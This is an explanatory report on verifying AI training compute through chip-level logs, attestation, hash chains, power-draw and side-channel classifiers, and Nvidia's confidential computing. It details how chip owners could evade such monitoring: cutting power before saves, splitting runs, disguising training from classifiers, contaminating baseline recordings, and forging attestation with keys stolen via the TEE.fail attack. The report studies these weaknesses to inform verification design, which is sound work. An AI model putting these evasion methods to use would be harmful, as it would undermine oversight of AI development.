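# Logging AI training compute with tamper-resistant chips that store no secrets

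## What is chip-level compute logging, and whom must it convince?

Chip-level compute logging is a proposed way to check how companies and states use AI hardware. Each accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a data-centre GPU) would keep a running record of its work, and an outsider could check that record without trusting whoever holds the chip. The main quantity of interest is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty hardware mechanisms and lists on-chip metering among those that look technically plausible but have no working prototype.

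War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a hypothetical agreement in which such a log would matter. The United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a set quantity of computation. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters on both sides generate tamper-evident records, in which interference leaves traces that an inspection can find, and a joint secretariat compares them with inventories of chips. Each government then suspects that the other may own chips it never listed, or may have listed them all but be submitting records that understate what they did. Actual diplomacy is far less advanced. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that when the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, neither government explained how anyone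 would monitor compliance.

In this report, the owner is the party that holds the chips, and the verifier is the party that checks the owner's claims. Under domestic law, the owner is usually a company and the verifier a regulator. In a treaty like the one above, each state is both owner and verifier.

### Why count computation

People can copy training data and algorithms almost for free, which makes them hard to control. Ansari identifies three ways in which computation is different. It is detectable because large runs draw a lot of power in physical buildings, excludable because a government can deny someone chips, and quantifiable. Training runs can be physically large. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, according to Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

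Very few firms can supply hardware in such quantities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and only ASML builds extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Parties to a treaty could therefore install loggers and begin an inventory at a handful of places. The treaty could also leave nearly everyone else alone, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

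The number of operations in a training run is less closely tied to danger than to the chips used, and the tie to danger weakens as better algorithms let developers get more capability from a run that stays under the regulatory threshold. Ansari also found that the EU, the United States and Britain all currently trust developers to report their own compute figures.

### What a log has to establish

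Suppose one accelerator's record for March reaches the secretariat. Before adding it to a national total, the verifier has to accept three claims:

- **Identity:** the record comes from this particular, genuine chip.
- **Work:** the chip did what the record states, and no more.
- **Integrity:** nobody has altered the record or cut it short.

The chip's identity, the accuracy of its counter and the completeness of its log can fail separately. An owner might impersonate the chip with an ordinary computer that generates plausible entries. It might tamper with the counter, so that a genuine chip certifies a wrong number. Or, with chip and counter both sound, it might hand over the entries for January to October and leave out the two months in which the big run took place. Since each chip in a run like Llama 3's contributes only about one part in 16,000 of the compute, the verifier needs a total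 across chips, which can be only as accurate as the list of chips it is based on.

Cryptography has standard tools for parts of this. One is the hash, a short number calculated from data of any length. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. An owner can hand over a hash today, keep the data private, and later reveal the data and show that it hasn't changed. This is called a commitment, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, builds both of its main verification schemes on commitments.

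*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design in which devices on a data centre's cables hash everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, $k$ randomly chosen checks hit at least one false record with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, however many records there are. With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. By inference, the same calculation would apply to entries in a chip's log. Random checks would not reveal entries that the owner never submitted, because the auditor can only sample entries that are in the log.

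A hash also doesn't show who made it, so designers use digital signatures for that. The chip holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It calculates a signature from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message without the private key. In the compute accounting that O'Gara and colleagues describe, meters on the chip measure its activity, a security module signs the measurements, and a verifier who received the public key beforehand checks them.

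Attestation is evidence that a device gives a remote party about its identity and the software it runs. Much of the technology for this already exists for commercial reasons. For example, Google uses on-chip mechanisms to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

In today's chips, the private key is typically a stored key, a secret number kept permanently in digital memory. A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed the message. The verifier concludes that it was the chip because nobody else should have the key. O'Gara and colleagues describe how this can fail for chips that prove their location by answering signed messages. An owner who can read the key can load it on to another chip somewhere else, which then answers as if it were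 the original. This suggests that a log would be even easier to forge, because any computer with the key, not just another accelerator, could sign whatever count the owner chose.

### Failures outside any log

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, the verifier has to confirm that models were produced as claimed and have the required properties. For undeclared uses, it has to confirm that known data centres are fully accounted for, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. On-chip records can help verify what happens in known data centres, but they can't help with a hidden one, because the verifier doesn't know to ask for its records.

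Enough AI chips are untraced that a large training cluster could be hidden among them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owning company. The other 4.5 million include about 1.1 million that Epoch attributes to China without naming a company, and a larger number spread across smaller firms and unknown holders. Untraced chips are not necessarily concealed, but a cluster the size of Llama 3's would need less than half a percent of them.

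Smuggling and renting widen the gap. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. He has pleaded not guilty. A developer can also train on rented machines in a third country, which its own state's inventory will never include. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that American rules issued in November 2026 oblige overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China and Russia to identify their end users.

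An owner could also escape a compute threshold by splitting a training run into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation from the research organisation RAND in which the training of the language model BLOOM, about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, becomes 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. Even if every chip's record were accurate, the run would go unnoticed unless somebody combined the records. War on the Rocks treats split runs as a problem of accounting and attribution, and clandestine clusters as a problem of detection. Better chips would help a little with the accounting but would not help detect clandestine clusters.

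### The owner as attacker

Chip security has mostly been developed to protect users from outsiders, but here, as O'Gara and colleagues stress, the user is the possible attacker. The owner keeps the device in its own building for perhaps three years, the working life O'Gara and colleagues assume for an accelerator, and can buy others to practise attacks on. CNAS cautions that firms do not typically design commercial versions of these security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both the verification of compute workloads and anti-tamper hardware as unsolved problems.

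Such an attacker can target the chip in several ways. A side-channel attack extracts hidden information from the chip's timing, power use or emissions while it runs. An invasive attack opens the chip or its package to read or change what is inside. O'Gara and colleagues note that the electron microscopes and ion beams used for this are getting cheaper. Fault injection disturbs the chip, for example through its supply voltage, to cause computing errors, which may include errors in the usage counter.

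Ansari matches these to attackers. He expects companies to look mostly for flaws in firmware and the checking logic. Well-funded groups can also measure power use and induce voltage faults with commercially available equipment. States can edit individual circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that even they would do this on thousands of chips, one at a time. He worries more about a backdoor added during design or manufacturing. Petrie and Aarne, however, can imagine a state setting up a systematic process to disable the safeguards on many accelerators. The disagreement is mainly about the cost of attacking each chip, which depends heavily on the chip's design.

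How much risk the owner can take matters as much as its equipment. In domestic oversight, one of the settings Petrie and Aarne consider, the cheater is a company that must keep its cheating secret. Any employee might talk, so it can involve only a few trusted people, and it will prefer tricks that pass for accidents, such as a firmware flaw it doesn't report or a few altered chips that it lists as lost. The second excuse is plausible because hardware often fails. In one 54-day stretch of the Llama 3 training, Meta counted 466 interruptions and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware faults. As a precedent, Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in modifying cars to pass emissions tests.

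In treaty verification, the potential cheater is a state. It too must stay hidden, since open defiance would leave nothing to verify, but it can assign hundreds of specialists to the task. It may also have helped design or manufacture the hardware, and could have left a subtle weakness there to exploit later. Both the state that reads the log and the state it reports on must be able to trust it. The latter owns the chips and has to believe that the logger is not a listening device, but Harack and colleagues regard it as infeasible to verify the whole structure of a leading-edge chip after it is made, except perhaps by methods that destroy it.

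Enforcing a treaty requires more of the hardware than verifying compliance does, because the hardware must prevent future forbidden use. A state that has decided to break its commitments openly does not care whether its tampering leaves marks, and might assign thousands of experts to it. Petrie and Aarne conclude that enforcement requires tamper-responsive hardware, which detects tampering and reacts, for example by permanently disabling the chip. They think tamper-evident hardware is enough for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with large numbers of devices unnoticed.

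Logging is a form of verification, because a log records what has already happened. It therefore doesn't have to withstand the hardest opponent, a state willing to smash its loggers or refuse to hand over the records, since either act would expose that state. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat such refusal as itself a violation, much as inspectors presume in nuclear non-proliferation. When a state doesn't openly refuse, how much doubt to tolerate is a political choice. According to War on the Rocks, in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists, and that year's treaty didn't cover underground tests.

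So the opponent to plan for is a well-equipped state that wants to go unnoticed, and a stored key is an attractive target for such a state. Seals and inspections can reveal that someone has opened a chip, but they may not reveal that someone has inferred its key from power measurements. Signatures made with the copied key would presumably look exactly like real ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore make it a design requirement that nobody can use a stolen key to falsify a device's claims.

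One response is to guard the key better. Some proposals go further and replace the stored key with a physically unclonable function, a structure whose behaviour depends on manufacturing variations that cannot be copied. Such a device is key-free, but it may still contain a hardware secret, which is any information, digital or physical, whose disclosure breaks the scheme. A secret-free device would contain no such information, so learning everything about it would not help its owner break the scheme. It would still need a sound counter, because someone can interfere with a counter without knowing any secret, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a trustworthy security module gives worthless output when its input is corrupt.

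## How would a chip measure training compute and keep the record?

A counter has to produce a figure that a treaty can use, and that figure is fairly easy to estimate for a language model. A model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The hardware processes text as tokens (short pieces of words), calculates the model's prediction in a forward pass, and then works out how each weight should change in a backward pass. Running a finished model, called inference, takes only forward passes.

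In a forward pass, each token costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) therefore uses an estimate of $2NT$ operations for $N$ parameters and $T$ tokens. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Training therefore costs about

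$$C \approx 2NT + 4NT = 6NT.$$

Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and achieves 40% of that in practice. The run then takes about 4.2 million chip-hours, or 17 days on 10,000 chips, and each chip performs 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A verifier who knew only the chip-hours could conclude that the run used at most 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is two and a half times the true figure.

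The treaty would also have to define an operation. The formula leaves out part of the model's attention mechanism, which takes more operations as the text gets longer. It also counts the operations the algorithm requires, and the chip may execute a different number. A log should record the number format along with the count, because a chip's peak speed can depend on the format. Nvidia's older A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers.

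### Where the measurements could come from

Accelerators already contain performance counters, which tally arithmetic operations, memory accesses and transfers between chips to help programmers find out why their code is slow. These would give the most direct measure of the compute used in the example run, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that the user can control and reset them. They propose secure meters that count the same things but cannot be reset by the user, backed by a counter that only goes up and keeps its value when the power is off.

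Flash memory is too slow to record every operation and would wear out, so the chip might save its count once an hour. A capacitor could power one last save if the electricity fails. Without it, an owner could cut the power just before each hourly save, which in the example run would leave up to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip unrecorded each time. The chip could instead round its count up whenever it restarts, but this would overstate the compute used by honest owners whose machines crash.

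Power use offers a check on the counters, because every operation costs energy. Petrie and Aarne consider it hard to falsify without physical modifications. Converting energy into a number of operations is the difficult part. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power as

$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t),$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ the energy per operation and $P_0$ the overhead, such as cooling and idle circuits. The owner can change $r$ through the number format, the values it multiplies and the supply voltage. If the owner runs its declared work more cheaply than the verifier has to allow for, it can spend the energy it saves on hidden work. The energy budget then permits at most

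$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

hidden operations. Here $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest plausible costs of a declared operation, $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the lowest cost of a hidden one, and $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy.

From measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a power trace alone could leave room for hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This is a worst-case bound, but a schedule designed to match the energy of honest work did hide at least 0.41 of capacity. With the tightest extra restrictions they considered, the bound fell to 0.059. If those fractions applied to the example cluster, 0.41 of its capacity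 would be about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to hide a second run of the same size, and 0.059 would be about 9 × 10²³. Power measurements can therefore reveal that a counter is badly wrong, but they can't replace it.

A chip's own counter cannot show how large a training run is, because an accelerator helping to train a huge model does much the same matrix multiplications as one doing a small job by itself. Network traffic shows which chips are working together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that owners could try to disguise these connections by sending data through the servers' ordinary processors instead of the direct links between accelerators, though this would probably be slower. Owners could also use a few compromised devices to connect supposedly separate clusters. Comparing what one chip sent with what another received would catch some false records, if the verifier monitors both chips.

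An accelerator's memory is the most revealing source because it holds the accelerator's share of the model. An auditor could use the contents to check claims about the model's design and follow its progress. But an owner who knew when the reading would happen could swap in other data first. Petrie and Aarne also warn that if a separate device reads the memory over the server's internal connections, a sophisticated attacker may be able to feed it false data. They also consider monitoring the kernels, the small programs sent to the accelerator. A list of kernels would allow a precise count of compute if the accelerator ran them faithfully. To test whether it did, a trusted processor could repeat a random portion of each calculation and compare the results.

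### Shavit's snapshots

An early proposal relied on memory contents and did not count operations on the chip at all. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested that each chip should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. (Chinchilla is a language model whose training took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations.)

The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the work at random moments, copy the weights in memory to the owner's storage and calculate their hash. The timing has to be random so that the owner cannot swap in fake weights beforehand. The chip would either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it, send it to a server the verifier trusts and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work.

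The owner would also keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. When an inspector found a hash on a chip, the owner would have to produce the matching transcript, and the two sides would check that the training it describes produces the hashed weights. They could then calculate the compute used from the transcript. This works only if it is very hard to invent a false training history that ends in exactly the right weights, which Shavit considered plausible but did not prove.

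Inspectors would need to visit only a sample of chips. Suppose the limit is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, half the size of the example run, and the owner has 100,000 chips. To go from the limit to twice the limit within 30 days, the owner needs at least 1,157 chips running at full speed, or 1.16% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one from that period. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 1.1% chance of holding incriminating evidence. By the same calculation as for random checks of records, about 210 inspections give a 90% chance of finding some. Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help the owner, because inspectors would have more opportunities to sample each one.

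Under the scheme, the firmware may not find a model's weights, because different programs store them in different parts of memory. Shavit also saw no straightforward way for the firmware to detect whether a chip was training a model or doing something else, such as simulating the climate. Until someone found one, owners would have to be allowed some chips without the logging firmware. Checking the transcripts would also be difficult, since repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original and might not reproduce exactly the same weights.

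Later work has kept the snapshots and tried to make them easier to check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides training into blocks and records hashes for them. A client picks some blocks, recomputes them in a protected area of a processor and accepts small rounding differences. Because the company being checked calculates the hashes, this can show that the recorded work is consistent, but presumably not that the company did no other work. Petrie and Aarne treat snapshots as a relatively simple option when the owner is willing to reveal a lot to auditors, and suggest also logging kernels and network traffic. In 2026, Ansari still listed transcript checks among the mechanisms that need more research.

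### A second processor to watch the first

With a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, the machine does much of the auditor's work. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), proposed putting a small "secure processor" next to each accelerator. It mentioned an effort to build a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, though the unit was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

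*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 version of the design, renamed this component the guarantee processor. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure, and has access to all the data and instructions that pass in or out. The owner could use it to prove that a model took less than a certain amount of compute without disclosing the exact amount. The guarantee processor signs such claims with a private key, so the published design relies on a secret key.

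Petrie and Aarne call a component on the data path an interlock. It can treat the accelerator as a black box, which makes it easier to add to different kinds of chips and reduces the need to trust their makers. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put it in the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the wider network of the data centre. Outside firms could build a replacement controller, and current controllers already have programmable processors and can read the accelerator's memory. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory but only 128 gigabytes per second over the connection that leads to the wider network, so an interlock next to the memory would have to handle more than twenty times as much data.

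Adding up operations across many chips is difficult because the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept one running total, B would report 3,000, which includes A's 2,000. A would then add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000 instead of the correct total of 3,000.

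Petrie and Aarne solve this by having every interlock keep a separate count for each chip that could have influenced its data:

1. Each accelerator is switched off and on again to clear its memory. Its interlock creates a new session number and starts a count at zero.
2. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole list of counts.
3. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are missing from its own list. For chips already on the list, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

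If $L_i(j)$ is the count that interlock $i$ holds for chip $j$, a message from chip $k$ changes it to

$$L_i(j) \leftarrow \max\{L_i(j),\, L_k(j)\}.$$

The compute behind a result is the sum of the entries in its list. In the small example, A's list ends up with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes accelerators normally exchange.

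An owner could try to hide earlier operations by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were fresh data. To prevent this, the interlock would log a hash of any substantial data from outside, and an auditor would have to confirm where the data came from, for example by checking that people wrote the text. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash had existed for some time. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per session and a three-month delay, an owner would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by restarting.

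The method depends on each interlock having an accurate count of its own accelerator's computation. Petrie and Aarne assume this and suggest obtaining the count from performance counters, kernels or power use, so the method shares those sources' weaknesses. It may also miss computation that never leads to a message. If a model generates practice problems for its successor and the owner discards the failures, the computation spent on them might not appear in the successor's total.

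### Chaining the entries together

Once the chip has a count, it needs to store it so that nobody can quietly change it later. A hash chain does part of this job. Each new entry $e_n$ is hashed together with the previous hash:

$$h_n = \text{Hash}(h_{n-1},\, e_n).$$

Suppose a chip in the example run writes one entry an hour, or about 417 in total, and the verifier holds the final hash. If the owner lowers the count in entry 200, hash 200 and every later hash change, so the last one no longer matches the verifier's copy. Deleting the entry has the same effect. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) applies a related idea to benchmarks of graphics processors. It links each published number by hash to the observation and the check behind it, so a reader can audit the whole archive offline.

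The chain doesn't protect against tampering if only the owner has it. Anyone can calculate a hash, so the owner could change entry 200, recalculate every hash from there on and hand over a chain with no visible flaw. The owner could also make up the entire chain.

The verifier therefore has to receive the latest hash regularly during the run. After each deposit, the owner can no longer rewrite the entries it covers. With daily deposits, at most the last 24 entries remain open to change, and a missing deposit is a warning. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so 10,000 chips would send only 320 kilobytes a day. The entries themselves could stay private. Shavit's trusted server would have served much the same purpose. Deposits prevent later changes to the record, but they don't show that the count was right or that a chip, rather than an ordinary computer, wrote the entry.

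### What the example log would contain

No standard format exists for such a log, but the designs above imply roughly what each chip would have to write every hour:

| Item | In the example run | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session and entry number | One session, entries 1 to 417 | Reveals gaps |
| Start and end time | One hour per entry | Gives the total of 4.2 million chip-hours |
| Operations, by number format | About 1.4 × 10¹⁸ in 16-bit arithmetic | Adds up to 6 × 10²⁴ across all chips |
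| Counts received from other chips | Up to 9,999 other sources | Shows that the chips worked on one model |
| Hashes of outside data | Training text and any starting weights | Exposes work carried over from an earlier run |
| Hash of the weights, at random times | A few per chip | Ties the log to a training transcript |
| Previous hash | 32 bytes | Reveals edits and deletions |

The list of counts would take up about 280 kilobytes, but a full description of every kernel would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, which comes to about 15 gigabytes per chip over the 17 days and 150 terabytes for the cluster. They conclude that a large cluster would have to analyse these records across many devices, because no single device could store them all.

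The operation count alone would not prove that training took place. Inference with the same model takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the cluster could also reach 6 × 10²⁴ by processing 30 trillion tokens for customers. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference but uses all of it for one large training run. The hashes of the weights would help distinguish training from inference, since weights change only during training. Several researchers have also tried to tell the two apart using physical measurements.

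### Telling training from inference

These prototypes classify what a chip is doing but do not count its operations. Once per second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They ran 162 workloads on nine models of graphics processor. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

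The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and updating the classifier to catch them. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of attempts to hide training spread over several chips. On single chips, the best disguises came from an evader who could study the classifier's inner workings. The classifier caught 43% to 87% of these cases when it had not seen the particular disguise before.

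Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics favours the verifier, because training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. But a verifier who doesn't know the token count can't make that comparison directly, since inference on three times as many tokens would use about the same energy. Their results also depend on the readings being genuine, and the owner's software collects them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) notes that this software could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work.

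Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The most successful disguise mixed a lot of inference with small updates to a few added weights. When the classifier had not seen this disguise before, its detection rate was 48–88% (95% confidence interval). Adding a rule that detects the dip raised the interval to 98–100%.

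Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained to resist disguises detected all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also labelled as training every recording of prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. The version without that training flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed the hardest of the three hidden runs.

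Kimpson therefore asked the easier question of whether the chip's current is consistent with the work the owner declared. He first recorded the current during permitted work, then set an alarm for anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one small model on one chip, and the disguises were not designed to beat this monitor. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training.

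The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because it takes place on the owner's chip. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed the hidden run that was hardest to detect. The verifier had no warning, because permitted work set off no extra alarms. Undisguised training still triggered the alarm more than 99% of the time, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the permitted work.

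## Why are stored keys a weak point in today's chips?

Each entry in the example log would need a signature, because anyone can calculate a hash chain. Nvidia's recent accelerators already sign statements about themselves, using a key that Nvidia puts into each chip at the factory. Nvidia built this feature, GPU Confidential Computing, for cloud customers who want to hide their data from the cloud operator, and it publishes few details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of the design from Nvidia's patents and from intercepted messages between its software and an H100.

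The feature depends on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot see inside. The customer's program starts in a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, which comes from Intel or AMD. That virtual machine sends work to the accelerator over an encrypted connection. The customer therefore has to check two devices from two manufacturers.

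### From the factory to the remote check

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into each chip's fuses, a kind of permanent memory. Only a small security processor inside the accelerator can read the key, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025).

The chip combines its fused secret with hashes of its firmware to produce another key pair, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation, and a chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to Nvidia. The chip signs the attestation key's certificate with its fused key, and Nvidia's provisioning authority signs the fused key's certificate. The other three certificates lead from that authority up to Nvidia, and the last is a root certificate that Nvidia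 signs itself.

Software in the protected virtual machine checks the accelerator as follows:

1. It collects the certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied it.
2. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a report from the accelerator and checks the signature against the attestation certificate.
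4. It downloads Nvidia's list of correct hashes for the driver and firmware versions named in the report, and compares them with the hashes the chip supplied.

A remote party can use a service to check the attestation evidence. Intel's service checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the accelerator's report to Nvidia's attestation service. Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators release the keys for the encrypted connection only after the attestation chain passes, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

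### What the signed report covers

The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. If all the hashes match Nvidia's list, the verifier knows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running approved firmware with approved settings. The report doesn't record how much compute the chip has used, so a chip that had just spent 17 days on the example run could presumably produce the same 64 hashes as one that had sat idle.

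Attestation could still support a log indirectly. If Nvidia wrote firmware that counted operations, the attestation report would include the firmware's hash, so a verifier could confirm that the chip was running it. The firmware could then sign its hourly log entries with a key from the same chain.

### The damage from one stolen key

An owner who copied a chip's key could use a laptop to sign log entries showing the chip as idle while it did undeclared work. The false entries would pass every check until Nvidia revoked the key.

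In the example run, this would hide one ten-thousandth of the computation. To hide all of it, the owner would need the keys of all 10,000 chips, or one key from further up the chain. Anyone with the provisioning authority's private key could certify a new key in the name of any chip. A verifier could detect the new key by recording each chip's public key when it leaves the factory, but that record would not detect a copy of the chip's own key.

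Revoking a stolen key depends on somebody noticing the theft. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that someone must first report the compromise to the manufacturer, which may then take time to act. In compute logging, the thief may be the chip's owner, who has no reason to report it. Revocation also casts doubt on older log entries, because the thief can sign new ones with old dates. Regularly depositing hashes of the log would protect entries from before the theft, if the verifier could establish when the theft happened.

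Sakurai writes that makers of trusted execution environments know the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it, so they may not need to steal the key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses the technology, suggests that the American government could legally compel Intel or AMD to hand over such keys in secret, though it calls this speculative. If the post is right, and the same holds for Nvidia, the United States could forge logs for its own accelerators without touching them, and China would have little reason to accept those logs.

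Signatures also depend on the mathematical assumption that nobody can feasibly calculate a private key from the matching public key. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards set by the US agency NIST and are not an immediate threat to the public.

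### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that hobbyists could observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory for less than $1,000 with secondhand equipment. Earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000, and companies that relied on trusted execution environments had often argued that physical attacks required a laboratory and expensive equipment.

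The researchers extracted the keys that Intel servers use to certify their attestations, even though the servers had all the latest security updates and Intel's system rated them fully trustworthy. With such a key, they could sign any report they liked on any computer. According to the Ritual employee's post, one forged report passed at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements, and the attack takes about 15 minutes.

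The result for AMD was narrower. A 2026 poster by Chuang and colleagues describes taking signing keys from a program inside one of AMD's protected virtual machines, but not taking AMD's own attestation key.

They also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose participants all share one master key. They extracted a different key from one participant's machine, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read all of the network's confidential data. A logging system in which many chips shared a secret would presumably have the same weakness.

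At 15 minutes per machine, copying keys in bulk would be practical for a state. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested holds eight accelerators, so the example cluster would need about 1,250 such servers. One team working around the clock would finish in 13 days. The attack doesn't require editing circuits, which Ansari doubted even a state would do to thousands of chips one at a time. But the stolen keys would belong to the servers' main processors, not the accelerators, which matters for what *TEE.fail* showed about Nvidia.

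### A stolen key and a borrowed report

Chuang and colleagues ran a programming notebook and a chatbot interface without any hardware protection, and both passed Nvidia's attestation. They did this without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. They forged the processor's report and signed it with the help of a stolen Intel key. The accelerator's report was genuine but came from a different computer.

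Normally, the software in the protected virtual machine checks the accelerator, and the processor's report shows that the software is unaltered. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they no longer needed to run that software. Apparently nothing else tied the accelerator's report to the computer that presented it.

The theft worked because the Intel key was exposed to an attacker who could watch the server's memory. *TEE.fail* is therefore strong evidence against trusting any log whose credibility depends on the server's main processor, as Nvidia's current attestation does. It does not show that anyone can extract Nvidia's fused key for $1,000, because that key stays with a security processor inside the accelerator.

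Removing the stored key would prevent only key theft. An attacker could still relay a genuine report from another chip without extracting a secret from it. For example, an owner might submit an idle chip's log as if it came from a busy one.

### Outside the threat model

In *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the research, Intel repeated its earlier position that physical attacks of this type fall outside its threat model, which sets out the attackers a product is meant to resist. The response lists three affected generations of server processor, including the Xeon 6. When researchers published two similar attacks shortly before, Intel said it would not assign them entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It advised anyone relying on attestation to check how well the machines are physically protected. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*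 (2025), AMD likewise treats such attacks as out of scope and plans no mitigations for that reason.

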